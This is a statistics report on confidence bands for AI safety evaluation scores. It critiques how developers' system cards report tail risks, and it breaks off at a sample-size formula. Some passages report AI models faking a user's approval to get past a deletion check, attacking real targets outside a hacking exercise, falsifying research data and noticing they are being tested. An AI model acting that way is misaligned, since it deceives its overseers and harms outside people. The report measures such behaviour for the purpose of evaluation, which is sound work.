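# Confidence bands for the distribution of AI evaluation scores

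## Score distributions, intervals and bands

A confidence band is a pair of curves, one below and one above an estimated curve, that together contain the whole true curve with a stated probability. A confidence interval, the ordinary error bar, bounds a single number. Statisticians draw bands around regression lines, survival curves and distribution curves. A distribution curve shows how a set of scores spreads from low to high.

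The single number reported in an AI evaluation is usually an average or a failure rate, often with no error bar. According to Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics. For safety questions, an average can also hide rare but serious failures. A chatbot that answers 999 people harmlessly but helps the thousandth poison someone has an excellent average. Such failures lie at the upper end of the distribution, where there are few transcripts to base estimates on.

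### From prompt to score

In this kind of evaluation, the model under test is given a prompt and responds, perhaps over many turns and with tools. A judge, usually another language model, reads the transcript and scores its severity, here from 1 (harmless) to 10 (worst).

Bloom, for example, is an open-source tool described on the research blog of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). One AI agent writes scenarios to draw out a particular behaviour, such as sabotage or flattery of a user's delusions. A second agent plays out each scenario with the target model, simulating the user and any tool results. The judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appeared. The documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* divides the work in the same way between an auditor, a target and a judge. Anthropic has used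 Petri, a related tool with an auditor and a judge, in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

We need statistics because the 1,000 prompts are a sample. We want to know how the model would behave across all the prompts that the same process could have produced, and another sample of 1,000 would give somewhat different scores.

### Two models with the same mean

In this hypothetical running example, a developer draws 1,000 prompts independently, collects one answer to each from model A, and has a judge score the transcripts. Model B, also hypothetical, is included only for comparison.

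| Score | A: transcripts | A: share at this score or below | A: share at this score or above | B: transcripts | B: share at this score or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 70.0% | 100% | 500 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 150 | 85.0% | 30.0% | 388 | 88.8% |
| 3 | 70 | 92.0% | 15.0% | 112 | 100% |
| 4 | 40 | 96.0% | 8.0% | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 18 | 97.8% | 4.0% | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 10 | 98.8% | 2.2% | 0 | 100% |
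| 7 | 6 | 99.4% | 1.2% | 0 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 99.8% | 0.6% | 0 | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 100% | 0.2% | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.0% | 0 | 100% |

Models A and B both have a mean score of 1.61, and the usual 95% intervals for the means overlap, running from 1.54 to 1.69 for A and from 1.57 to 1.65 for B. But A produced 40 transcripts that scored 5 or worse, while B produced none above 3. The means are equal because A also gave more answers that were entirely harmless.

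The cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a population, written F, gives the share of the population scoring x or less for each score x. The empirical distribution function (ECDF), shown in the table's "or below" columns, is the same function computed from the sample. It rises in steps, by 1/n for each of the n transcripts, and converges to F as the sample grows.

The other two terms are ways of reading the same curve. A quantile reads it sideways: the 99th percentile is the lowest score at which the curve reaches 99%, which is 7 for A and 3 for B. The tail share at a threshold is the share of transcripts scoring at or above it. Since scores are whole numbers, the tail share at 8 is 1 − F(7), and for A's sample that is 1 − 0.994, or 0.6%. Bloom's headline metric, the "elicitation rate", is a tail share with the threshold at 7. (Conditional value at risk, the average score among the worst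 stated fraction of cases, also summarises the tail.)

### An interval for one tail share

With the threshold fixed at 8, each transcript either reaches it or does not. If the prompts are independent, the number of transcripts that reach it follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. In the sample, 6 of 1,000 transcripts score 8 or higher. If the true share were 0.6%, another sample of the same size could easily have had 3 or 10.

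A pointwise interval expresses the sampling variability of one number as a range. Its quality depends on its coverage, which is how often intervals computed the same way from repeated samples would contain the true value. The 95% in a 95% interval describes this long-run rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that people commonly misread it as a 95% probability that the true value lies in the interval just computed.

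The exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, comes from testing every candidate value of the true share and discarding those that the data make implausible. For an upper bound on 6 hits in 1,000:

- If the true share were 1%, six or fewer hits would turn up in about 13% of samples. That is not rare enough to rule 1% out.
- At 1.5% the figure is below 1%, so 1.5% goes.
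- At about 1.2% it is 5%, and the bound stops there.

So an observed 0.6% is compatible with a true share twice as large. In practice, the bound can be computed without a search, because it is the 95% quantile of a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of hits plus one (here 7) and the number of misses (here 994).

If the true share of hits is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent transcripts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Model A never scored 10 in 1,000 transcripts, so the upper bound on its true share of 10s is about 0.3%. Gupta and colleagues used a suite of 100 transcripts, for which the bound would be almost 3% if there were no hits and the draws were independent.

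Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and credited the formula to Hanley. They were writing for surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications and might have concluded that the risk was zero.

The interval in most textbooks would lead a reader to that conclusion. It uses the normal approximation and extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed share p̂, where the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). When p̂ is 0 or 1, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. For model A at score 10, it runs from 0% to 0%. At score 9, with 2 hits, its lower end is negative.

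These problems extend beyond edge cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage of the nominal 95% interval when the true share is 0.5%, close to the 0.6% in the running example. Coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because the interval from a sample with a single hit ends at 0.5006% with 591 observations, which includes the true share, and at 0.4997% with 592, which excludes it. These errors are in the unsafe direction, since the whole interval lies below the true share. The textbook precaution of expecting at least five hits and five misses does not solve the problem. Brown and colleagues show that worst-case coverage under this rule is no better than 87.5%, even in the limit of very large samples.

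Coverage falls short by less when the true accuracy is away from 0 or 1. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, the nominal 95% interval covered 92.5% of the time at 100 questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and measures the spread of the results, also fell short at that sample size, and Arawjo warns against it for samples under 100. It also doesn't help when there are zero hits, because every resample is then all zeros.

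Researchers disagree about what to use instead. The exact interval's coverage never falls below its nominal level but often exceeds it, and Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" unless strict coverage is required. For small samples they prefer the Wilson interval, among others, and Bowyer and colleagues also recommend it. It keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from the candidate share instead of the observed one, so it does not collapse to zero width when there are no hits. For a tail share in a sample of 1,000, the exact one-sided upper bound is only slightly higher than Wilson's, at 1.18% against 1.16% for 6 hits and 0.30% against 0.27% for zero hits. But if the true share were just above 0.27%, about 6.7% of samples would contain no hits, and Wilson's nominal 95% bound would hold only about 93% of the time. When the claim is that severe behaviour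 is rare, the exact interval's guaranteed coverage seems worth a bound that is two or three hundredths of a percentage point higher.

From here on, this report uses 95% confidence and gives a one-sided upper bound for each tail share. The bound allots the whole 5% chance of error to underestimating the share, which is the error that matters. A two-sided exact interval for the same 6 hits would split the 5% between both ends and run from 0.22% to 1.30%.

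### Many thresholds at once

Nothing in the scores makes 8 the right threshold. Bloom uses 7, and a cautious reader might prefer 5. It is easy enough to compute a bound at each:

| Threshold | Observed tail share | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| 6 or more | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 7 or more | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| 8 or more | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 9 or more | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

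Each row's bound has at least 95% coverage, but the table as a whole does not, because the bounds can fail in different samples. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (2025) illustrates this with the effects of an antiretroviral therapy on two kinds of immune cell. If each interval has 95% coverage, the pair has less. For two independent intervals, joint coverage is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

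Tail shares from one sample are not independent, since a transcript that scores 9 counts towards both the share at 5 and the share at 8. This overlap does very little to raise the joint coverage of their intervals. With model A's shares as the truth, the estimates at 5 and at 8 have a correlation of only 0.38. Two-sided intervals that each cover exactly 95% of the time would then jointly cover about 91% of the time, if the sampling errors were normal. For all eight thresholds from 2 to 9, the same calculation gives joint coverage of roughly three-quarters.

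In symbols, write L(x) and U(x) for the lower and upper limits at score x. Pointwise coverage means:

for every x, P( L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) ) ≥ 0.95

Simultaneous coverage means:

P( L(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ U(x) for every x ) ≥ 0.95

The words "for every x" have moved inside the probability. A confidence band, in the sense used from here on, satisfies the simultaneous condition.

Studies in other fields report the same shortfall. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) states that the joint coverage of separate intervals is unknown and usually much lower than the nominal level, especially when there are many intervals. In simulations with network data, *A Pairwise Differencing Distribution Regression Approach for Network Models* (2026) found that the joint coverage of pointwise intervals fell further below the nominal level as the number of thresholds grew. The coverage of simultaneous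 bands stayed at or slightly above 95% in every configuration.

The remedy is to widen the limits, and the methods differ in how much. Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the thresholds. Nine thresholds can vary, from 2 to 10, so each bound must hold with 99.4% confidence, and model A's upper bound at 8 rises from 1.2% to about 1.5%. This keeps the total error within 5% however the errors overlap, but makes the limits wider than necessary when they do. A "sup-t" band accounts for the overlap. It finds how large the biggest standardised error across all thresholds tends to be and widens every interval by that factor. *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications* (2021) starts from the binomial distribution of the ECDF at each point and uses simulation to tighten the pointwise level until the joint coverage is right. The oldest approach, the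 Kolmogorov-Smirnov band, has the same width everywhere.

The band's extra width lets a developer choose a threshold after seeing the results. If the developer reports the threshold at which its model does best, a pointwise bound loses its 95% guarantee because the choice depended on the sample. A band keeps its guarantee because it covers every threshold at once. *Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* (2016) proves that inverting a band for the CDF also gives a band for all the quantiles simultaneously, with no loss of coverage.

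The two kinds of limit look alike on a plot. In reinforcement learning, where researchers compare algorithms using a handful of training runs, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended plotting the whole tail distribution of scores instead of a single average. The shaded regions around its curves are "pointwise 95% confidence bands", made with the bootstrap. The nominal 95% confidence level applies to each vertical slice of the shading separately, and the level for the whole curve is lower.

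## How frontier developers sample and report today

Developers publish most of their safety results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. To draw a confidence band around one of those results, a reader needs to know what the developer sampled, how many independent draws it made, who scored the transcripts and how many transcripts received each score. Anthropic and OpenAI explain the sampling fairly well but mostly omit the counts for each score.

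### Anthropic's behavioural audit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a large audit of the kind that produces severity scores. The audit starts from about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. As with Petri, one model (here called the investigator) runs each test and another judges it, here on several dozen dimensions such as sycophancy, fraud and help with biological weapons. The investigator can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and give the target real tools on isolated computers. It can also rewind and try again, so one investigation may contain dozens of conversations.

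Two investigator models each work through the conversation scenarios once, which gives about 4,100 investigations per target. Anthropic plots the average score on each dimension with a 95% confidence interval.

Both investigators start from the same scenarios, so the effective sample size is probably below 4,100. Nobody drew the scenarios at random from real use, which Anthropic lists first among the audit's blind spots. The interval around a mean can therefore only describe how the mean might have changed if the same people had written another 2,100 scenarios in the same way, not how often users will encounter the behaviour.

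The judge also scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about personal finance gets a score for harmful sexual content. Suppose 100 of the 4,100 investigations concern biological weapons, and a model gets the worst score, 10, in 20 of them and a 1 in every other investigation. It has failed a fifth of the relevant tests, but its mean on that dimension is 1.04, against 1.00 for a model that never fails. Anthropic acknowledges that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. Such comparisons are reasonable because every model faces the same mix of scenarios, but two models with equal means can still have very different tails, as models A and B did.

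Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, served as the judge and as one of the two investigators. The other was a variant of Mythos 5 without safeguards. If Mythos 5 tends to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, the error affects all 4,100 scores, and the interval doesn't widen to reflect it.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of the alignment chapter against internal discussions. One objection in its review was that the published list of blind spots didn't mention that few scenarios covered some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise.

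### Percentages with a ± sign

Anthropic reports its other safety tests as percentages. In the largest test, it sends the model single harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and measures the share of responses that do not help with the harm. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored 94.67% (± 0.73%) and Claude Opus 5, an earlier release, scored 96.34% (± 0.16%). The caption of the results table does not define the ±.

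Evaluators disagree about whether the ± sign should be followed by the standard error or the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about twice as large. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary over repeated samples. The main argument for reporting it is that a reader can easily combine two standard errors to compare models, or multiply one by whatever factor a stricter confidence level requires. The argument against plotting standard errors is that many readers assume any error bar is a 95% interval, which makes the results look about twice as precise as they are. One standard error either side of the estimate covers the true value only about 68% of the time.

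Whether the ± figures are 95% half-widths or standard errors matters for Fable 5.1, which scored 1.67 points below Opus 5. Assuming the two results are independent, the gap is about 4.4 standard errors if the figures are half-widths, which is too large to plausibly be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the gap is only 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about one time in forty.

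Another of Anthropic's tables suggests what the unlabelled ± figures mean. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, again without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% (± 14%) of cases, Fable 5 in 58% (± 14%) and Mythos 5 in 54% (± 14%). With 50 conversations per model, these percentages would be exactly 30, 29 and 27 out of 50, and each 95% half-width would round to 14 points. If 14 points were one standard error, there would have been only about 12 conversations per model, and no whole number out of 12 or 13 rounds to 60%. The figures are therefore almost certainly 95% half-widths.

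With so few conversations, the test can detect only large changes. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's overall performance in this area as comparable to Mythos 5's. The 6-point difference between them has a 95% interval of roughly 20 points either way, so Fable 5.1 could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 26 points better. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released later that September, Anthropic also describes a slightly lower score on election integrity as "within the margin of error." The phrase means that the test did not detect a difference, which is weak reassurance when the margin is wide.

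The interval around 94.67% is oddly wide, more than three times as wide as the one for Fable 5 on the same test (± 0.21%). Using about a seventh as many prompts would have that effect. Anthropic could have counted the seven translations of a prompt as one unit, or it could have run fewer prompts. The same model's result on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, has an interval of ± 0.08%, which makes a change in counting method less likely.

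#### Results of 0% and 100%

Some of the intervals extend beyond 100%, a common problem with the normal approximation. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%) on single harmful requests about child safety, which gives an upper limit of 100.05%. With the claude.ai system prompt, its score in the self-harm conversations rose to 94% (± 7%), which gives an upper limit of 101%. If 94% means 47 conversations out of 50, the exact one-sided upper bound on the failure rate is 14.8%, compared with 13% from the reported interval.

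Results of exactly 0% or 100% have no interval. Fable 5 scored 100% in those same claude.ai conversations, so its score appears beside Fable 5.1's 94% (± 7%) as if it had no uncertainty. With no failures in 50 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

Fable 5.1 also refused 0% of harmless requests in the single-request test without a system prompt. The interval for its claude.ai result on that test implies about 36,000 prompts. If Anthropic used a similar number here, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the refusal rate at about 0.01%. Both 0% figures are reported without intervals, so readers can't see that one bound would be several hundred times the other.

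All of these calculations treat the conversations as independent, which probably understates the uncertainty. In a new test of influence operations, Anthropic generates 10 conversations from each of 16 scenarios. Conversations with the same simulated persona and tactics will tend to succeed or fail together.

#### Rates below 0.01%

Anthropic also runs an automated monitor over Fable 5.1's use inside the company. In "less than 0.01% of monitored completions", the monitor found the model getting around restrictions to do what a user had asked. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Some other behaviours appeared in less than 0.001% of completions.

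Anthropic gives neither the number of flagged completions nor the total. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.01% would require a random sample of about 30,000 completions with no cases, or about 47,000 with one. Internal traffic may well be far larger.

Sampling error may not be the main problem. If the monitor reads all the traffic, the rate comes from a full count of what it flagged in that period, not a sample. The uncertainty is in how many cases it missed and whether outside customers use the model as Anthropic's staff do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the monitor and the company's tests of it in an appendix.

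### OpenAI's simulated deployment

OpenAI takes more of its prompts from real use. For the main safety benchmarks in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it uses conversations representative of difficult cases in production, where its existing models were not yet responding well. For factual accuracy, it uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error. Because OpenAI chose hard prompts, the resulting rates are not realistic. It warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic, much as Anthropic cautions about its audit.

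The two companies also count long conversations differently. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. For simulated mental health conversations, OpenAI reports the share of assistant messages that comply with policy. A model that gave one dangerous reply out of 20 in every conversation would score 0% by Anthropic's method and 95% by OpenAI's. The conversation seems the better unit for measuring rare, severe failures, since one dangerous reply may be enough to cause the harm.

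OpenAI's largest alignment test comes much closer to a random sample of use. It starts with 54,218 past tasks that its own employees gave to Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI then:

- keeps the conversation up to the last turn as it was, and has GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each write a new final turn;
- uses another language model to simulate the responses of any tools, with the option of running code in a reconstructed workspace;
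- has a monitor read the model's reasoning and grade the turn for misalignment from 0 to 4.

Severity level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 means actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%), none of them at level 4.

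This is the most informative tail result in either company's card because it has a defined population, a large sample, a severity threshold with a stated meaning, and counts. OpenAI's text gives no interval for these rates, but readers can compute one from the counts. If the tasks are independent, the exact upper bound on Astra's rate is 0.084%.

This bound doesn't account for the simulation's limits. Only the final turn is new, so problems that Astra would have developed over several turns can't appear. The simulated tools are also imperfect. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real trajectory from a pair, it chose the Astra simulation 42.6% of the time, where perfect realism would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about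 internal use, not as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

OpenAI reports uncertainty differently from test to test. It gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It describes a worse result on hateful images as "not statistically significant". But its table of misbehaviour in simulated workplaces gives only percentages, without the number of trials, even though several of the percentages for Astra are 0.0%.

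OpenAI does add a warning to one result of zero. Astra never attacked a decoy server planted in a set of very hard hacking problems, whereas Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI points out that the test involved only two planted services and provides little evidence about other tasks. More attempts on the same two services would tighten the statistical bound but wouldn't show how Astra behaves on other tasks.

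For multi-turn jailbreaks, OpenAI reports a worst-case measure in which the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, used a similar measure for instructions hidden in web pages and files. It estimated an 8.5% chance for Astra and a 27.0% chance for Sol that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. Such figures reflect the tail of the distribution more than an average does, but they depend heavily on the number of attempts.

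### Outside testers

Institutes that test models for developers report plain counts more often. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

For 2 cases in 500, the textbook interval again starts below zero, while the exact upper bound is 1.3%. A reader can calculate that bound, or any other, from the counts, but must first reconstruct them if the developer prints only the rate and its standard error, 0.4% (± 0.28%). Developers should therefore print the counts for a tail share. For a mean over thousands of transcripts, it makes little difference whether they print standard errors or intervals, as long as they label them.

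Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates the institute's earlier test of Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs of a hacking challenge, this time with real internet access, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with an upper bound of about 34%. The small sample hardly weakens the finding, because nine such runs are a serious problem whether the true rate is 10% or 30%.

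Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, took far more samples from a much narrower setting. In one simulated research task, a near-final version of Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra falsified no data in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause. On its own, that result puts an upper bound of 0.015% on the falsification rate, but only for that task and prompt, because all 20,000 runs repeat one situation. Apollo gave the low rates little weight for other reasons, because it had only three days for testing and the model frequently remarked that it was being tested.

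Some important conclusions do not rest on a sampling statistic. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one benchmark task, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. A confidence interval for the benchmark would cover only part of that evidence, so METR expresses its uncertainty in words. A confidence interval can be computed for a human trial, but it is wide when there are few participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a trial in which 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed a biology task in 16 hours without the model. The two-sided 95% interval for that share runs from 54% to 96%.

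### The designs side by side

The table compares the main tests. A dash marks a detail that does not accompany the result.

| Test | Sampled unit | Answers per unit | Judge | Model version | Statistic | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, behavioural audit | Scenario (about 2,100) | Usually 2, one per investigator | Claude Mythos 5 | Final snapshot | Mean score | 95% |
| Anthropic, single harmful requests | Prompt, in seven languages | – | – | Final snapshot | Share harmless | ±, unlabelled |
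| Anthropic, influence operations | Scenario (16) | 10 conversations | Grader with a rubric | Final snapshot | Share appropriate throughout | – |
| OpenAI, simulated deployment | Past Codex task (54,218) | 1 new turn | OpenAI's monitor | One version | Counts and shares by severity | None in the text |
| OpenAI, fixed jailbreaks | Adversarial prompt | – | – | One version | Share refused | 95% |
| UK AI Security Institute on Astra | Simulated attempt (about 500 per wording) | 1 | – | One version | Count | None |
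| Apollo Research on Astra | Run of one task (10,000) | 1 | – | Near-final version | Count | None |

A snapshot is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. Each test in the table uses a single version of the new model, so its result describes that version and doesn't show how much the result would change if the developer trained the model again.

Google is absent from the table because it spreads the relevant information over several documents. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its evaluation approach. A separate publication, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), deals with severe risks. It covers four risk areas and takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. Both models are older than Gemini 4.

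### Published tail shares

Neither Anthropic's account of the Fable 5.1 audit nor OpenAI's account of its simulation includes a confidence band or a severity distribution with a count for each score. Anthropic does report a tail share in its card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness on a scale from 1 to 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 or higher means that readings of the model's internal activity connect its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, whereas a mean of the scores would have no such interpretation.

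OpenAI comes closest to a distribution. Besides the flags at level 3, it reports that 13.62% of Astra's tasks received a 1 or a 2. Its text combines those two levels, but this still leaves three thresholds, enough for a coarse one-sided band. Using Bonferroni's correction from the previous section, each of the three bounds must hold with 98.3% confidence:

| Severity | Observed share of Astra's tasks | Exact upper bound, one threshold | Upper bound, all three together |
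|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 13.68% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| 3 or more | 0.063% | 0.084% | 0.090% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.0055% | 0.0076% |

Covering all three thresholds at once raises the middle bound by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. These figures assume that the tasks are independent and that the monitor graded them correctly. Both assumptions are doubtful, since one employee's tasks probably resemble each other and a monitor can miss things. Anthropic could publish the data for a finer band without running any new tests, because it already has about 4,100 scores for most dimensions of its audit. Ten counts per dimension, one for each possible score, would be enough to draw the whole curve.

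## The Kolmogorov-Smirnov band

To draw a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) band, we plot the ECDF and add the same margin above and below it at every score. For 95% coverage, the margin must be large enough that in at least 95% of samples the ECDF stays within that distance of the true curve at every score.

Write F̂ for the ECDF. The largest vertical gap between F̂ and F is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

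D = sup |F̂(x) − F(x)|

Here "sup" (supremum) means the largest value over all scores x. On a scale from 1 to 10, D is the largest of nine gaps, because both curves reach 100% at a score of 10. We can't calculate D from a sample because F is unknown, but we can find a limit that D is unlikely to exceed.

### The DKW inequality

In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that large values of D become exponentially unlikely as the sample grows. In its modern form, their inequality is:

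P( sup |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of independent draws and ε is the margin, or half the width of the band. To find the margin for a permitted error rate α, set the right-hand side equal to α and solve:

- 2 exp(−2nε²) = α
- 2nε² = ln(2/α)
- ε = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

For a 95% band, α is 0.05 and ε is about 1.358/√n, which gives 0.136 for 100 transcripts, 0.061 for 500 and 0.043 for 1,000. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, a 2025 paper on verifying software with random behaviour, clips the band at 0 and 1, since no share can lie outside that range. For model A, the hypothetical model with 1,000 transcripts, 99.4% of the sample scored 7 or less, so the band at 7 runs from 95.1% to 100%.

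As with a single tail share, a safety claim usually needs only a one-sided bound. Underestimating the tail means that F̂ is higher than F, and the one-sided inequality covers exactly this error:

P( sup (F̂(x) − F(x)) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The one-sided inequality has no factor of 2, so the margin is √( ln(1/α) / (2n) ), or about 1.224/√n at 95%. For 1,000 transcripts it is 0.039. With 95% confidence, the true share of scores above any threshold is therefore at most 3.9 percentage points higher than the share in the sample. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the inequality in the same way to the performance scores of AI agents, where low scores are the dangerous ones.

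The 1956 proof left the constant C in front of the exponential unspecified, so nobody could calculate a margin from it. In 1958, Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured that C could be 1 in the one-sided case. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved this for bounds of at most one half, which include any error rate a developer would use. The two-sided constant of 2 holds without that condition. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removed the condition from the one-sided case.

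No constant below 2 would work, as Dudley (2011) explains in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*. The reason goes back to 1933, when Kolmogorov worked out how D behaves in very large samples from a continuous distribution. The probability that D exceeds M/√n approaches an infinite series:

2 exp(−2M²) − 2 exp(−8M²) + 2 exp(−18M²) − …

The leading term of the series is the DKW bound, and the other terms are tiny at the confidence levels people use. At M = 1.3581, the MIT course notes *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012) give 0.05000041 for the leading term and 0.04999963 for the full series. The DKW bound is therefore almost exact for continuous scores and large samples.

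### Why the shape of the distribution does not matter

The margin depends on n and α but not on F, so we can compute the band without knowing the distribution we are trying to estimate.

The proof in the MIT notes starts with a way to simulate scores. If we draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and take the lowest score x at which F(x) is at least U, that score has exactly the distribution F. For example, if we use model A's sample shares in place of F, any U up to 0.70 gives a score of 1, any U above 0.70 and up to 0.85 gives a 2, and so on. We can therefore treat every transcript's score as if it had come from a hidden uniform number.

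A transcript then scores x or less exactly when its hidden number is F(x) or less. So F̂(x) is the share of the n hidden numbers that fall at or below the height t = F(x). If Û(t) is the ECDF of those numbers, the gap at score x is Û(t) − t, and therefore:

sup over x of |F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ sup over t of |Û(t) − t|

The right side does not involve F, so for any distribution of scores, the problem reduces to how far n uniform random numbers deviate from being perfectly evenly spread. That problem only has to be solved once. If F is continuous, F(x) takes every value between 0 and 1, so the two sides are equal.

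#### Scores with only ten values

Severity scores are discrete. Hundreds of transcripts tie at each low score, and F rises in at most ten jumps. Under model A's shares, it takes the values 70%, 85%, 92% and so on, with nothing in between. The left-hand side therefore covers only a few of the heights on the right, so its largest gap cannot exceed the largest gap on the right. The band is still valid but wider than necessary.

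For model A, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov band is much wider than 95% coverage requires. The curve starts at 70%, so it skips the heights near 50%, where the ECDF's sampling variation is greatest. If the true shares equaled model A's sample shares, the nominal 95% band would have about 99.7% coverage, according to a normal approximation.

*The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit* (Massey, 1951), which helped to popularise the method, does not cover discrete populations, though it observes that grouping scores into intervals tends to lower D. Correcting for this is difficult because the distribution of D depends on F once F has jumps, so a single table can no longer serve every population (Facchinetti, 2009, *A Procedure to Find Exact Critical Values of Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*). If we knew that model A's shares were correct, a one-sided margin of about 2.5 points, instead of 3.9, would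 give 95% coverage. Smoothing the curve does not solve the problem either. *Explicit confidence bands and intervals for distribution functions and their derivatives* (Adell, Alcalá and Sangüesa, 2026) uses the DKW inequality to build bands around smoothed curves, but those bands require a continuous F.

### Exact margins for small samples

The DKW inequality is an upper bound on a probability, so its margin is slightly too large at any finite n, even for continuous scores. Statisticians have published exact margins since the middle of the last century. Facchinetti recalculated them for samples of up to 35, and O'Connor and Kleyner (2012), in *Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tables*, list every sample size up to 40. For larger samples, the MIT notes suggest the approximation 1.358/√n − 0.19/n, which supplies the last row here:

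| Draws | Exact 95% margin | DKW margin | DKW is wider by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.563 | 0.607 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.429 | 5% |
| 20 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 3% |
| 40 | 0.210 | 0.215 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.134 (approximate) | 0.136 | 1% |

With five draws, both margins are too wide to be of much use. With 1,000 draws, they differ by about two hundredths of a percentage point.

Exact calculation used to be slow for large samples. *Computing the Two-Sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distribution* (Simard and L'Ecuyer, 2011) reports that one exact method took three hours to compute a single probability for 10,000 observations, and it presents a much faster program that switches between methods. A test of whether data fit a particular distribution may need exact probabilities. For a confidence band on a few hundred transcripts or more, the DKW formula is good enough, especially since the exact tables also assume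 continuous scores and therefore give bands that are too wide for severity scores.

### How many transcripts a chosen width requires

Rearranging the formula for ε gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

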